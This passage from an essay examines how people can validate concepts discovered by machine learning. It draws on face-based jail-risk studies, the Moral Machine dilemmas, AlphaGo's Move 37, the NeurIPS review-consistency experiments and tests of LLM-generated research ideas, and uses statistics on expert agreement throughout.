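Next, 54 people each saw 50 pairs of faces that differed in predicted chance of jail. They earned five cents for each correct answer and learned the right answer after each guess. At first they did little better than chance, but they reached 67% after 30 pairs and eventually nearly 70%. As with the tumour patches, the answer key came from a machine, so their improvement shows only that people can learn the machine's category. When asked what distinguished the faces, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person looked.

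The researchers then looked for a second feature by holding grooming fixed. One alteration takes hundreds of steps, so they could not ask people to rate every intermediate face. Instead they trained a new network on pairs of real defendants, one jailed and one released, who had the same ratings for grooming and skin colour. The network therefore had to use something else to tell them apart. Another 52 people studied faces altered with this network, and about 22% of their comments described how wide or full the face was. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this feature "heavy-faced". They concede that some of the new pairs still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age.

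### The Rorschach test problem

If Ludwig and Mullainathan had examined the altered faces themselves and written down "well-groomed", nobody could have told whether the idea came from the network or from them. They call this the "Rorschach test problem", because people can read a great deal into a pair of faces, as they can into an inkblot. It affects any study in which researchers interpret a network's output, such as the retina study, where the researchers drew up their 14 hypotheses by looking at altered photographs.

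The remedy is to have strangers with no stake in the result, rather than the researchers, describe the pairs. Three assistants who don't know the findings sort the descriptions into categories, and a description counts only if at least two of them agree on its category. A separate group of strangers then rates real photographs for the named feature, and the researchers check whether the ratings follow the network's predictions.

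What people named did not depend much on which pairs they saw. Among participants who had seen mostly different pairs from someone who mentioned grooming, 31% mentioned it too, compared with 35% of all participants.

This protects against one researcher's imagination, but many people could still imagine the same difference, because they share a picture of what a criminal looks like and untidiness is easy to put into words. A test would be to alter faces in directions unrelated to jail and count how many people still mention grooming. The later ratings give some protection, because a difference that people only imagined would not correlate with the network's predictions.

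The remedy also limits what the method can find. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that "whole new concepts that humans do not yet understand cannot be produced" this way. Their claim that grooming influences judges is new, but it relies on a very old concept.

### Checking the two features against real decisions

For grooming, 343 people rated 32,881 photographs on a nine-point scale. The researchers collected ratings of heavy-facedness in the same way for the test photographs. Both features were related to the network's predictions and to the judges' actual decisions.

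| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in jailing rate from the lowest-rated quarter to the highest | 5.5 points | 7 points |
| Fall for each standard deviation of the rating | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| The same, holding known traits and the other feature fixed | 1.0 point | 2.6 points |
| Effect of altering the face in an experiment | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |

The evidence is better for heavy-facedness than for grooming. Holding the other traits fixed halves the effect of grooming and leaves it on the border of statistical significance, but barely changes the effect of heavy-facedness. Heavy-facedness also predicts judges' decisions when the network's prediction is held fixed, so the label captures something the network missed.

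The grooming ratings were very noisy. Two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation $r$ of only 0.14. Averaging $k$ ratings raises the reliability to

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},$$

which is about 0.64 for the 11 or so ratings that each test photograph received. Noise of this kind usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so grooming may matter more than the table suggests.

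However, people rated grooming on the same form as attractiveness and competence. A good overall impression could have raised all these scores, just as the schoolchildren in Campbell and Fiske's example gave similar ratings for courtesy and honesty. Some of the apparent effect of grooming may come from that overall impression.

A defendant might also look unkempt because of drug use, mental illness or poverty, and the judge might be reacting to those. The two features remained related to judges' decisions when the researchers controlled for whether the defendant faced a drug charge, and also when they controlled for ratings of mental health and social status. But strangers made those ratings from the same photographs, so the ratings can't rule out that the judge was reacting to an illness mentioned in court.

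### People who work in the courts

The features were new to the research literature, but people in the courts might already have known about them. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. The staff talked about criminal records, misunderstandings of the law and judges' failure to appreciate the circumstances behind a record. The only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race.

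They then looked at pairs of real mug shots and guessed whom the judge had jailed. When asked afterwards which aspects of appearance mattered, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but other answers were far more common.

The staff's guesses were about as accurate as the network's predictions. In this sample, each explained about 1.7% of the variation in judges' decisions, and together they explained 3.4%, so the staff and the network must have been using mostly different information. With only 15 people, none of them judges, the study can't show that the whole profession was unaware of the two features.

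### An experiment with altered faces

None of this shows that a defendant's appearance causes a judge to choose jail. A well-groomed defendant may also speak more confidently or explain things better to a lawyer. To separate appearance from behaviour, the researchers recruited 500 people for each feature and asked them to imagine being the judge. Participants saw pairs of invented defendants, each with a synthetic face, a charge and a criminal record, and chose which one to jail. The researchers randomly chose one face in each pair to make tidier or heavier, and altered the other in the opposite direction. Each person judged about 37 pairs, giving more than 18,000 choices per feature.

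A defendant was 1.3 points more likely to go to jail with the less groomed version of the face ($p=0.055$) and 1.9 points more likely with the less heavy one ($p<0.01$). One sentence in the appendix gives the opposite direction, presumably by mistake, since the rest of the article is consistent.

These effects are small. The two faces in a pair differed by about four standard deviations, yet the effects were only about a quarter of the gaps in the court records. By comparison, participants were 31 percentage points more likely to jail a defendant whose charge and record put them in the riskiest tenth than one in the safest tenth. But participants earned a bonus for each choice that matched a statistical model's prediction of who was riskier, which gave them a reason to ignore the faces. Judges don't get this bonus, so the effect in court could be larger.

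The experiment shows that appearance can affect this kind of decision, but not that it affects judges. Altering grooming or heaviness also unavoidably changed other aspects of the face a little. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest field experiments that would better test the effect on judges, such as helping defendants tidy up before a hearing. In Chicago, where defendants appear by video, a court could vary the size of the screen.

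After the journal accepted the article, the researchers repeated the main analyses on the 19,009 cases they had set aside, with new ratings from 2,321 people, and got similar results. They had lost the original network's code and parameters, so they had to use two equally accurate replacements. This loss would have seriously undermined a study of what one particular network had learned, but it mattered little here because anyone can compare ratings of grooming with judges' decisions without using a network.

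### Principles behind the Moral Machine choices

A network can also reveal what is missing from an existing theory of how people choose. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. It collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, studied the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

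They started with a simple model. Each group has a value

$$v=\sum_i u_i l_i+\sum_m\lambda_m f_m,$$

where $l_i$ is the number of pedestrians of type $i$ (a girl, a doctor, a dog), $u_i$ is the value people place on that type, and the second sum contains penalties. One applies if saving the group requires the car to swerve, and another if the group is crossing illegally. The chance that someone saves the left-hand group is

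$$P(\text{left})=\frac{e^{v_\text{left}}}{e^{v_\text{left}}+e^{v_\text{right}}}.$$

If the left-hand group's value is higher by 1, for instance, 73% of people should save it.

The researchers also trained a neural network on the same information. The simple model did better with little data, but the network overtook it as the data grew. The network could combine the facts about a dilemma in any way, so its advantage suggested that people were following principles the simple model left out.

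To find those principles, one would normally look at the dilemmas where the simple model is furthest from people's actual choices. But if $g$ is the model's prediction, $f$ the true pattern and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the choices $y$, then on average

$$(y-g)^2=(f-g)^2+\sigma^2.$$

In a very large dataset, the biggest prediction errors will often come from noise in the data. In the worst case, more than 99% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans and save a dog and three cats, while both models predicted the opposite choice. Random variation could hardly produce such a result, so a recording fault seems more likely.

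Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network instead of with the raw choices. Where the two differed, the network had probably found a real pattern. They call this "scientific regret minimization", where "regret" means an error that the simple model could have avoided.

The comparison led the researchers to add principles about how the two groups differ, for example in age or sex, and this closed much of the gap between the models. It also suggested three subtler effects, which they named "criminal dehumanization", "age of responsibility" and "asymmetric notions of responsibility". An age of responsibility, for instance, would mean the penalty for crossing illegally depends on who is crossing, which the simple model can't express. The researchers then confirmed all three effects in new, preregistered experiments.

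The new experiments matter because the network is not independent of the original choices. If a quirk of the online game influenced people's answers, the network would have learned it too.

### How people decide and how they should

Both studies treat people's decisions as the right answers. Suppose the judges in some county jailed everyone with a tattoo. A network could discover the rule, strangers could learn and name it, and it would predict new decisions perfectly, but none of that would give another judge a reason to adopt it.

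Ludwig and Mullainathan note that one could argue that using a defendant's face is never ethical. They ask only the narrower question of whether faces predict rearrest well enough to explain how judges use them.

For each 10-point rise in the network's predicted chance of jail, judges jailed people about 7 points more often. The researchers calculated from how strongly judges respond to other signs of risk that the chance of rearrest would have to rise by 11.4 points to account for this. It rose by 6.1 points among released defendants. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, but the rise among them would have to be 28.8 points, nearly five times as large, to bring the overall figure up to 11.4. Even the 6.1 figure may overstate the rise in crime, because police may also be quicker to arrest people who look a certain way.

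The researchers tentatively conclude that judges are making errors. That conclusion depends on the legal rule that only risk should count, which did not come from the data. Under a different rule, the same figures could support a different conclusion. Even if faces predicted rearrest perfectly, one could still object to jailing people for the shape of their face.

The Moral Machine results have the same limit. Agrawal and colleagues call their model "exactly the kind of insight that is relevant to informing policy" on technologies such as self-driving cars, and regulators would want to know what the public will accept. But an experiment that confirms "criminal dehumanization" shows only that people dehumanize criminals, and few of them would want a car to do so on their behalf.

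Evidence about how people decide can still give them a reason to change, if they already accept a standard and are failing to meet it. A judge who believes that only risk should count, and who learns that judges jail untidy defendants more often than tidy ones who pose the same risk, has a reason to pay less attention to grooming. The study doesn't have to establish a new moral principle to provide that reason. A concept that required a new standard would be much harder to validate.

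### What could confirm a concept of how to decide

Suppose a network trained on hearing transcripts found that some judges consider whether anyone else could look after the defendant's children or elderly parents. Somebody might then propose that all judges should do so. Court records could show how often judges do this, but not whether they are right to. Testing the proposal would require a proxy for being right, and there are at least three candidates.

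Researchers could ask judges a year later which decisions they regretted, and check whether the judges who had used the concept regretted fewer. But judges see only some of their mistakes. In Mecklenburg County, out of every 100 arrests, judges released about 77 defendants, and police rearrested about 25 of them before their cases ended. Judges can regret those 25 releases, but they never learn how many of the 23 defendants they jailed would have stayed out of trouble. A concept that sends more people to jail will therefore tend to reduce regret, even if it is unjust.

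Researchers could partly correct for this by showing judges what happened to similar defendants whom other judges had released. Judges' regret would still depend on luck, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly, and on character, because a callous judge may regret nothing.

Researchers could explain the concept to judges, show them cases where it changes the decision, give them the best arguments for and against it, and ask whether they still accept it. This kind of reflection seems a better test than regret, because it can reveal principles that people follow but don't approve of. For example, many people who favour one group of pedestrians over another in a quick online game might change their minds if they saw the general rule behind their choices.

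People can reason their way into defending what they already do, and the order of the cases or the presenter's skill could affect the result. Researchers could randomize the order and use several presenters. If separate groups still reached the same conclusion, the method would be reliable, but the groups could all share the same prejudice. A new moral idea might also fail at first because it conflicts with what people already believe, and a panel of experts might not avoid that problem.

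Measuring the concept's effects on people comes closest to an outcome check. A county could randomly assign judges to use the concept or not, then count crimes, missed court dates, lost jobs and children taken into care. The results would not depend on anyone's opinion of the concept, but somebody would have to decide which effects to count and how to weigh them. Suppose the concept kept 100 parents out of jail for three months each and led to ten more thefts. The experiment could measure both effects precisely and still not show whether the exchange was worthwhile. Using the concept might also improve the average outcome while treating some defendants unfairly. For example, a person without a family would be more likely to go to jail than a parent who posed the same risk.

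A concept that did well on regret, reflection and effects on people would have a stronger case than one that did well on only one of them. But the three need not agree even when researchers measure them perfectly, unlike good measures of anxiety, which psychologists can expect to agree because they are all supposed to track the same trait. Someone who thinks it is wrong to jail anyone before conviction could accept every result of the county's experiment and still reject the concept.

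Supporters of the concept could at least say beforehand what would make them give it up. They might agree to drop it if most judges rejected it after seeing its effect on childless defendants, or if the children turned out no better off. The proposal could then fail a test, although people would still have to argue about whether those were the right tests.

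## What expert agreement shows about a new concept

When no result can settle a question, people usually ask experts. In a well-known case from Go, experts misjudged a machine's idea, and we know this only because a game of Go has a result. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. On the 37th move of the second game, it played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge.

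David Silver of DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, was there. He recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Go players learn from childhood to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. Some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, Snell (2016) quotes a *Wired* report that the commentators "couldn't even begin to evaluate the merits" of the move. A few professionals admired it, though. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

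AlphaGo's win is weaker evidence that Move 37 was good than it seems. AlphaGo won four of the five games in the match, so it might well have won this one with an ordinary move. A better test would be to play on from that position many times, half with Move 37 and half with the move a professional would have chosen, but this test also relies on games that finish with a result.

If Go had no final score and a panel of professionals graded each move instead, those who thought Move 37 was a mistake would have given it low marks, and those who couldn't evaluate it would have given no useful mark. A program trained on these grades would have learned not to play it. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games, and Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move. AlphaGo played it anyway because its later training rewarded winning. Rarity alone doesn't make a move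 good, since many terrible moves are just as rare.

Poker players had made a similar mistake. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat top professionals, partly by overbetting, which means betting far more than the amount already in the pot. Noam Brown, who led the team, says that strong players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players. They were right to ignore most overbets, but some are very effective, and professionals now use them much more.

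### The case for asking experts

Neither story shows that experts are foolish. Go players had tested their rule about shoulder hits in many games, and it was right about nearly all of them. A panel that is right about the usual case may be quite useful to someone who must judge a thousand candidate concepts, most of them worthless.

Asking experts about an idea is also much cheaper than testing it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a review took about half an hour and cost $25. When the same team later paid researchers to carry out some of the ideas, each project took about 103 hours and cost roughly $2,660, not counting computing, or about a hundred times as much as a review.

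Experts catch many errors that an automatic check misses. Any biologist could have said that the label "Herpes simplex infection" was unlikely to fit a feature found in leukaemia cells. Experts also know what others have already done. Of the 298 reviews that Si and colleagues collected, 80 linked to existing papers to show that an idea wasn't new.

Fields settle most questions by expert agreement. Scientists can repeat only a tiny share of the experiments they rely on, so they trust that competent people have looked for mistakes. Outcome checks also depend on expert judgment, and rejecting all such judgment would leave very few of them. For example, doctors decide what to record as the cause of a death, and specialists reviewed the definitions behind the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

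### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who reject almost everything will agree most of the time, even if they pick the few they accept at random. Cohen's kappa, which the Monza study used for its two pathologists, corrects for this. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected from chance.

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence chaired NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had two separate committees review the same 166 papers (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

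| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees made the same decision on 123 papers, so the observed agreement is 0.74. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and Committee 2 accepted 44. If each had chosen that many papers at random, they would have agreed to accept about 7% of the papers and to reject about 54%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.61. Kappa is therefore $(0.74-0.61)/(1-0.61)$, or about 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

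The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, a kappa of about 0.35. That kappa includes, as agreements, 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. Without them, kappa is 0.31. The committees would probably have rejected most of the withdrawn papers, so the true value is likely between the two.

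Kappa measures consistency, and judges can be consistently wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both committees had accepted the papers with the most references, their decisions would have been consistent but not correct.

### How much twenty opinions are worth

A larger panel reduces error only to the extent that its members make different errors. Suppose each judge's score is the true value plus an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The average of $n$ scores then has an error variance of

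$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

With $m$ independent judges it would be $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Twenty judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 provide about as much evidence as three independent judges ($20/6.7$). Adding more judges hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent judges, $m$, cannot exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation. Here that limit is 3.3.

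If judges are independent and each has a 70% chance of being right, a majority will be right about 95% of the time with 20 judges, but only 78% of the time with three.

The formula for the reliability of the grooming ratings uses the same algebra and counts whatever the raters share as signal. If they share a mistake, averaging more ratings raises the reliability without removing the mistake. The ratings alone can't show whether the raters share a mistake.

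The NeurIPS data suggest that reviewers on the same committee do share errors. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for how strict each reviewer is, about half the variation in scores reflects opinion shared by a paper's reviewers and half is individual. If that is right, averages of three reviewers from each committee should correlate at about

$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac13}=0.75.$$

The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence compare it with 0.50, but that is their model's figure for two single reviewers. Some of what the reviewers on one committee shared therefore seems to have been specific to that committee, perhaps because they discussed the papers. But the model is simple and could be wrong in other ways.

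In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after discussion and the authors' replies. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, a disagreement that no one could have seen from one committee alone.

### Why a filter on agreement removes new ideas

When judges have trained alike, their errors are most correlated where a concept departs furthest from their training. Go professionals who evaluate an ordinary move make different small mistakes, depending on which variations they examine, but they tend to make the same mistake about a move that breaks a rule they all learned as children.

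An invented example shows the effect on a filter. Suppose a machine proposes 100 sound concepts and 100 unsound ones. In each group, 80 fit what experts already believe and 20 do not. Five experts vote on each concept, and the table gives the average number of concepts that would pass under two rules.

| Kind of concept | Chance that one expert accepts it | Pass if four of five must accept | Pass if one is enough |
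|---|---|---|---|
| 80 familiar and sound | 80% | 59 | 80 |
| 80 familiar and unsound | 20% | 0.5 | 54 |
| 20 unfamiliar and sound | 30% | 0.6 | 17 |
| 20 unfamiliar and unsound | 10% | 0.01 | 8 |

Under the stricter rule, about 60 concepts pass, and nearly all of them are sound. But the panel would reject 19 or 20 of the 20 sound concepts that could have taught the experts something. Anyone who later checked the accepted concepts would conclude that the panel was excellent and never learn of these losses, just as judges never learn which of the defendants they jailed would have stayed out of trouble.

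The looser rule saves 17 of the 20 but also admits 62 unsound concepts. That may be acceptable if the next test is cheap, but not if it is a clinical trial. NeurIPS used a version of this rule in its 2021 experiment, accepting a paper if either committee wanted it and nobody found a fatal flaw. This added 92 papers to the conference.

### Reviewers and novel research

The invented figures assume that experts are harder on unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption on real grant reviewers in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They worked with an American medical school that was funding research on endocrine diseases, and asked each of 142 researchers to score 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, on a scale from 1 to 10. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, and the applicants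 didn't know who the reviewers were.

The researchers measured novelty without asking anyone's opinion. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what share of its possible keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. The predicted score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel (standard error 0.64), a difference of about one standard deviation of all the scores.

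At low levels of novelty, a small increase raised the score, which the straight-line estimate doesn't show. The penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Reviewers seem to like somewhat new ideas and mark down very new ones.

The researchers could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, so the most novel proposals may really have been worse. They controlled for the applicants' publications, the topic and the length of the proposal, among other things, and adding further controls did not change the result. They still say they can't rule out that novel research has lower expected value, and nobody carried out all 150 projects to check. Their measure of novelty is also crude, since a new idea may use an old combination of keywords.

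Reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal also scored it about a point lower than those whose expertise was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws. That would make specialists better critics, but it also means that a proposal's score depends partly on who reviews it.

The NeurIPS committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choice would have given about one. Agreement normally drops somewhat when the cutoff is this strict, because tiny differences in score decide the outcome, and the committees also considered how widely a paper would appeal. Still, a panel looking for the one machine-found concept in 30 that deserves attention faces the same difficulty.

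Agreement was just as poor on a moral question. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. This suggests that experts may struggle to certify a new concept of how judges should decide.

### Ideas rated before and after someone tried them

Si and colleagues' two studies come closer to an outcome check. In the first, 49 researchers each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, and a program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced others on the same topics. The team rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their source, and 79 researchers then reviewed them blind. The reviewers rated the machine's ideas as more novel, giving them 5.64 out of 10 and the researchers' ideas 4.84. That model is long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence about current machines, and the reviewers' behaviour is more relevant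 here.

The reviewers hardly agreed with each other. Si and colleagues repeatedly split them into two halves and checked whether both halves sorted ideas into the same top and bottom groups. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024. These three figures correspond to kappas of about 0.12, 0.32 and 0.44. Reviewers of finished papers can agree about the results as well as the ideas.

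In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out an idea assigned at random from topics they had chosen. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the resulting papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows the average scores before and after execution, and how well an idea's first score predicted its second.

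| | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation | Machine ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | −0.08 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 0.21 | 5.7 → 3.9 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 0.02 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 0.16 | 5.4 → 3.4 | −0.09 |

The machine's ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended up behind, though the gap was not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The first scores also barely predicted the second, which matters more to anyone who relies on a panel.

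With only 19 human and 24 machine ideas, the correlations are imprecise. The correlation for the overall score of machine ideas could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Noise would also have kept the correlations low, since only two to four people reviewed each idea the first time. A panel of 50 might have predicted better, but few real panels are that large.

The reviewers' comments explain some of the failure. Before the work was done, many reviewers assumed the idea they were judging would succeed. One wrote that the paper would be solid if the experiments worked, but that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers could see when a method was no better than a simple alternative or took too many resources to run. One machine proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, and the researcher assigned to it had to drop that experiment.

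Some changes the researchers made during the work also hurt the machine's ideas. For six of the ideas, they used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human participants. But the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out.

The fall in judged novelty is odd, because an idea doesn't become less new when someone tries it. The reviewers may have let disappointing results affect their judgment, or they may have seen the resemblance to earlier work more easily in a finished paper. In either case, the first panel's judgment of the ideas' novelty did not hold up, although experts ought to judge novelty well.

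These reviewers, unlike the grant reviewers, seemed to favour novelty. In the first study, their novelty ratings had a correlation of 0.725 with their overall scores. The two findings are compatible because Si and colleagues asked how novel an idea seemed, and people can recognise novelty only in an idea they understand. All the ideas were also about prompting, so none departed far from the field, and they were probably in the range where the grant reviewers also rewarded novelty. Together, the studies suggest that panels overrate ideas that seem new but resemble what they know, and underrate ideas that break with it.

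### Can better procedures fix this?

Hiding names is the simplest improvement. It stops reviewers from favouring famous colleagues, and from favouring or dismissing a concept because a machine found it. Keeping reviewers apart stops them from copying each other's mistakes. But blinding can't remove a habit that reviewers acquired years earlier. The grant reviewers worked under these conditions and still gave lower scores to the most novel proposals.

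Another improvement is to ask experts for forecasts and score them later. If an expert gives an event a probability $p$, the score is $(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A commentator who thought Move 37 was a blunder might have given AlphaGo a 30% chance of winning. AlphaGo won, so that forecast would have scored 0.49, while a forecast of 60% would have scored 0.16. One game is too little evidence to compare experts, but averages over a few hundred positions would show whose forecasts about strange moves are more accurate.

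Forecasts can be accurate. Before the results of the 2014 NeurIPS experiment were known, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence predicted 20%; the actual figure was 26%. Scoring judgments against outcomes can also show that a kind of expertise is weaker than it seemed. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the papers' review scores with their citations and found a correlation of only 0.05 among 414 accepted papers. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers could identify weak papers well but were poor at identifying strong ones. Citations are a proxy for quality, though, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation.

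Experts' forecasts can be scored only against outcomes that eventually occur. Scoring works well for a sign of dementia, even when the outcome is ten years away. If no result will ever show whether a concept is valid, experts can forecast only its observable consequences, such as whether people who use it will make more consistent decisions.

Experts could also learn the concept before judging it. The ophthalmologists who could not tell men's retinas from women's had no basis for an opinion until someone taught them what to look for. But once experts have learned a concept from a machine, their judgment is no longer independent of the machine's. If the machine is wrong, they may all repeat its error, so their agreement with it is mainly evidence that the teaching worked.

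One could test whether expert approval is informative by inventing a few equally plausible false concepts, teaching each expert a mixture of real and false ones, and asking which they would keep. If experts kept the false ones just as often as the real ones, their approval would not be evidence that a concept is real. To make the test fair, the people teaching the concepts shouldn't know which are false.

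Even a well-informed expert may not adopt a concept. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, often played against a program called Diplodocus, which opened with a risky naval strategy when playing Germany. He told Dharna and colleagues that experienced players, himself included, could probably improve their average results by copying it. He doesn't copy it, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. A panel of such players might reject the strategy while knowing that it works, because they prefer consistent results to a higher average.

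The last fix is to choose judges from different schools of thought. Suppose a panel of 20 has ten judges from each of two schools, with errors that correlate at 0.3 within a school and 0.1 between schools. The average correlation is then about 0.19, and the panel is equivalent to about 4.3 independent judges, compared with about three if all 20 came from one school. With four judges from each of five schools, it is equivalent to about 5.7. This helps only if the schools differ on the point at issue.

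In the grant experiment, about a third of the reviewers had published on the disease, a third had only co-written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to it. Outsiders gave higher scores overall, but distance from the subject did not change the penalty for novelty. However, all the reviewers worked at one medical school and had probably learned similar ideas about what good research looks like. The Augsburg pathologists and the survival network from Graz provided more independent judgments because they had learned in very different ways.

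Twenty copies of one language model would be a particularly bad panel, since their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. Different models would be better, but many have learned from much of the same text. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which reviews by language models focused on technical validity and addressed novelty less than experts' reviews did. Si and colleagues warn that machine reviewers may be more consistent than people but rely on spurious patterns.

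### What one can conclude from a verdict

In the invented example, a panel's rejection of a familiar concept cuts the odds that the concept is sound to about a quarter of what they were, while its rejection of an unfamiliar one barely changes them (a factor of 0.97). So when experts unanimously dismiss a concept that contradicts their training, their dismissal is little evidence that the concept is unsound. Their surprise is still a useful sign of novelty, as it was with the staff of the public defender's office.

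If at least four of the five experts accept an unfamiliar concept, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of 67, because the experts were so unlikely to approve of it. The true factor would be smaller if they shared some reason to be generous, such as admiration for the machine. Since 2016, people have probably given odd moves by strong Go programs the benefit of the doubt, whether or not the moves deserved it. Approval is also much weaker evidence when it comes from experts who learned the concept from the machine than from those who arrived at it themselves.

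An expert's reasons can matter more than the number of votes. When a reviewer says that a dataset doesn't exist, or links to an earlier paper with the same idea, anyone can check the claim, which isn't possible if the reviewer says only that the idea seems wrong. One checkable objection can outweigh 19 favourable opinions. A panel should therefore have to state what it thinks is wrong with a concept and what observation would change its mind.

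Disagreement among experts does not show that a concept is bad. With a kappa of about 0.3, reviewers will split on many good papers, and Cortes and Lawrence argue that some inconsistency is useful. Committees will make mistakes, and it may be better if they make different ones, so that no type of work is shut out every time. If the votes are scattered at random, the experts probably either lack a shared standard or haven't had the concept explained clearly. If the votes divide by school of thought, the schools probably expect different results in some case, and that case is the one to test.

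## What a successful lesson proves

Researchers can test a concept without relying on experts' opinions by teaching it to people and seeing whether they get better at a task. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) traces this idea to three standards for machine learning that the AI pioneer Donald Michie set out in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols a person could read. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better than they would by studying the same data on their own.

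*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a review of machines that automate research, adopts the ultra-strong standard and calls teaching a "bridge between machine discovery and human scientific understanding". King argues that if a machine could successfully explain a new principle to scientists, this would be important evidence that it had found more than an uninterpretable correlation. But people can also learn and use a correlation that has nothing to do with the subject. Under King's own criteria, a controlled study of human performance shows only that the explanation works, and showing that the claim is correct takes an independent experiment, observation or proof.

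Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment to meet Michie's standard. They disguised the rule for being someone's grandparent as a rule about which invented chemicals react and give off heat. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, found the rule. They then randomly divided 43 students into two groups. One group tried to work out the rule from the examples, took a seven-question test, read Metagol's rule and took a second test. The other group did an unrelated task, read the rule and took only the second test.

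Only one of the 22 students in the first group worked out the rule, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The others averaged 1.76 out of 7 before reading the rule and 5.24 afterwards. The second group, which had no practice test, averaged 4.33. That makes 4.33 the fairer score to compare with 1.76, and the difference is still about 3.7 standard errors. Guessing on the five yes-or-no questions would have earned 2.5 on average, so many untaught students probably gave no answer, which exaggerates the benefit of the lesson.

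The researchers had chosen the rule themselves, so they could mark the tests without relying on Metagol. If Metagol had learned a wrong rule, the students could have read and applied it just as easily, and only an independent answer key would have exposed the mistake. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on the machine having learned well.

Their earlier experiment, with 78 students, suggests that familiar concepts are easier to apply. Students who recognised one logical rule as "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who gave it a wrong name averaged 3.08. Recognising the rule may have helped them apply it, or the reverse. If recognition helps, a lesson is a harder test for a new concept, because students have no familiar name for it.

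### Correct rules that made people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as

$$E_{ex}=C_{ex}-C,$$

where $C$ is people's accuracy on new cases after studying examples and $C_{ex}$ is their accuracy after also studying an explanation of what a machine learned from those examples. The explanation is beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative.

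Researchers used a program that had learned to win at noughts and crosses. In three trials with the ordinary game, its explanations had no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well. They then disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources, selected 58 online participants with middling scores on a first test, and randomly assigned half to receive explanations in words and pictures. In the table, a pair means two marks in a line whose third space is empty.

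| Position | Rule in the explanation | Effect on later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Can win in one move | Complete a line | None detected |
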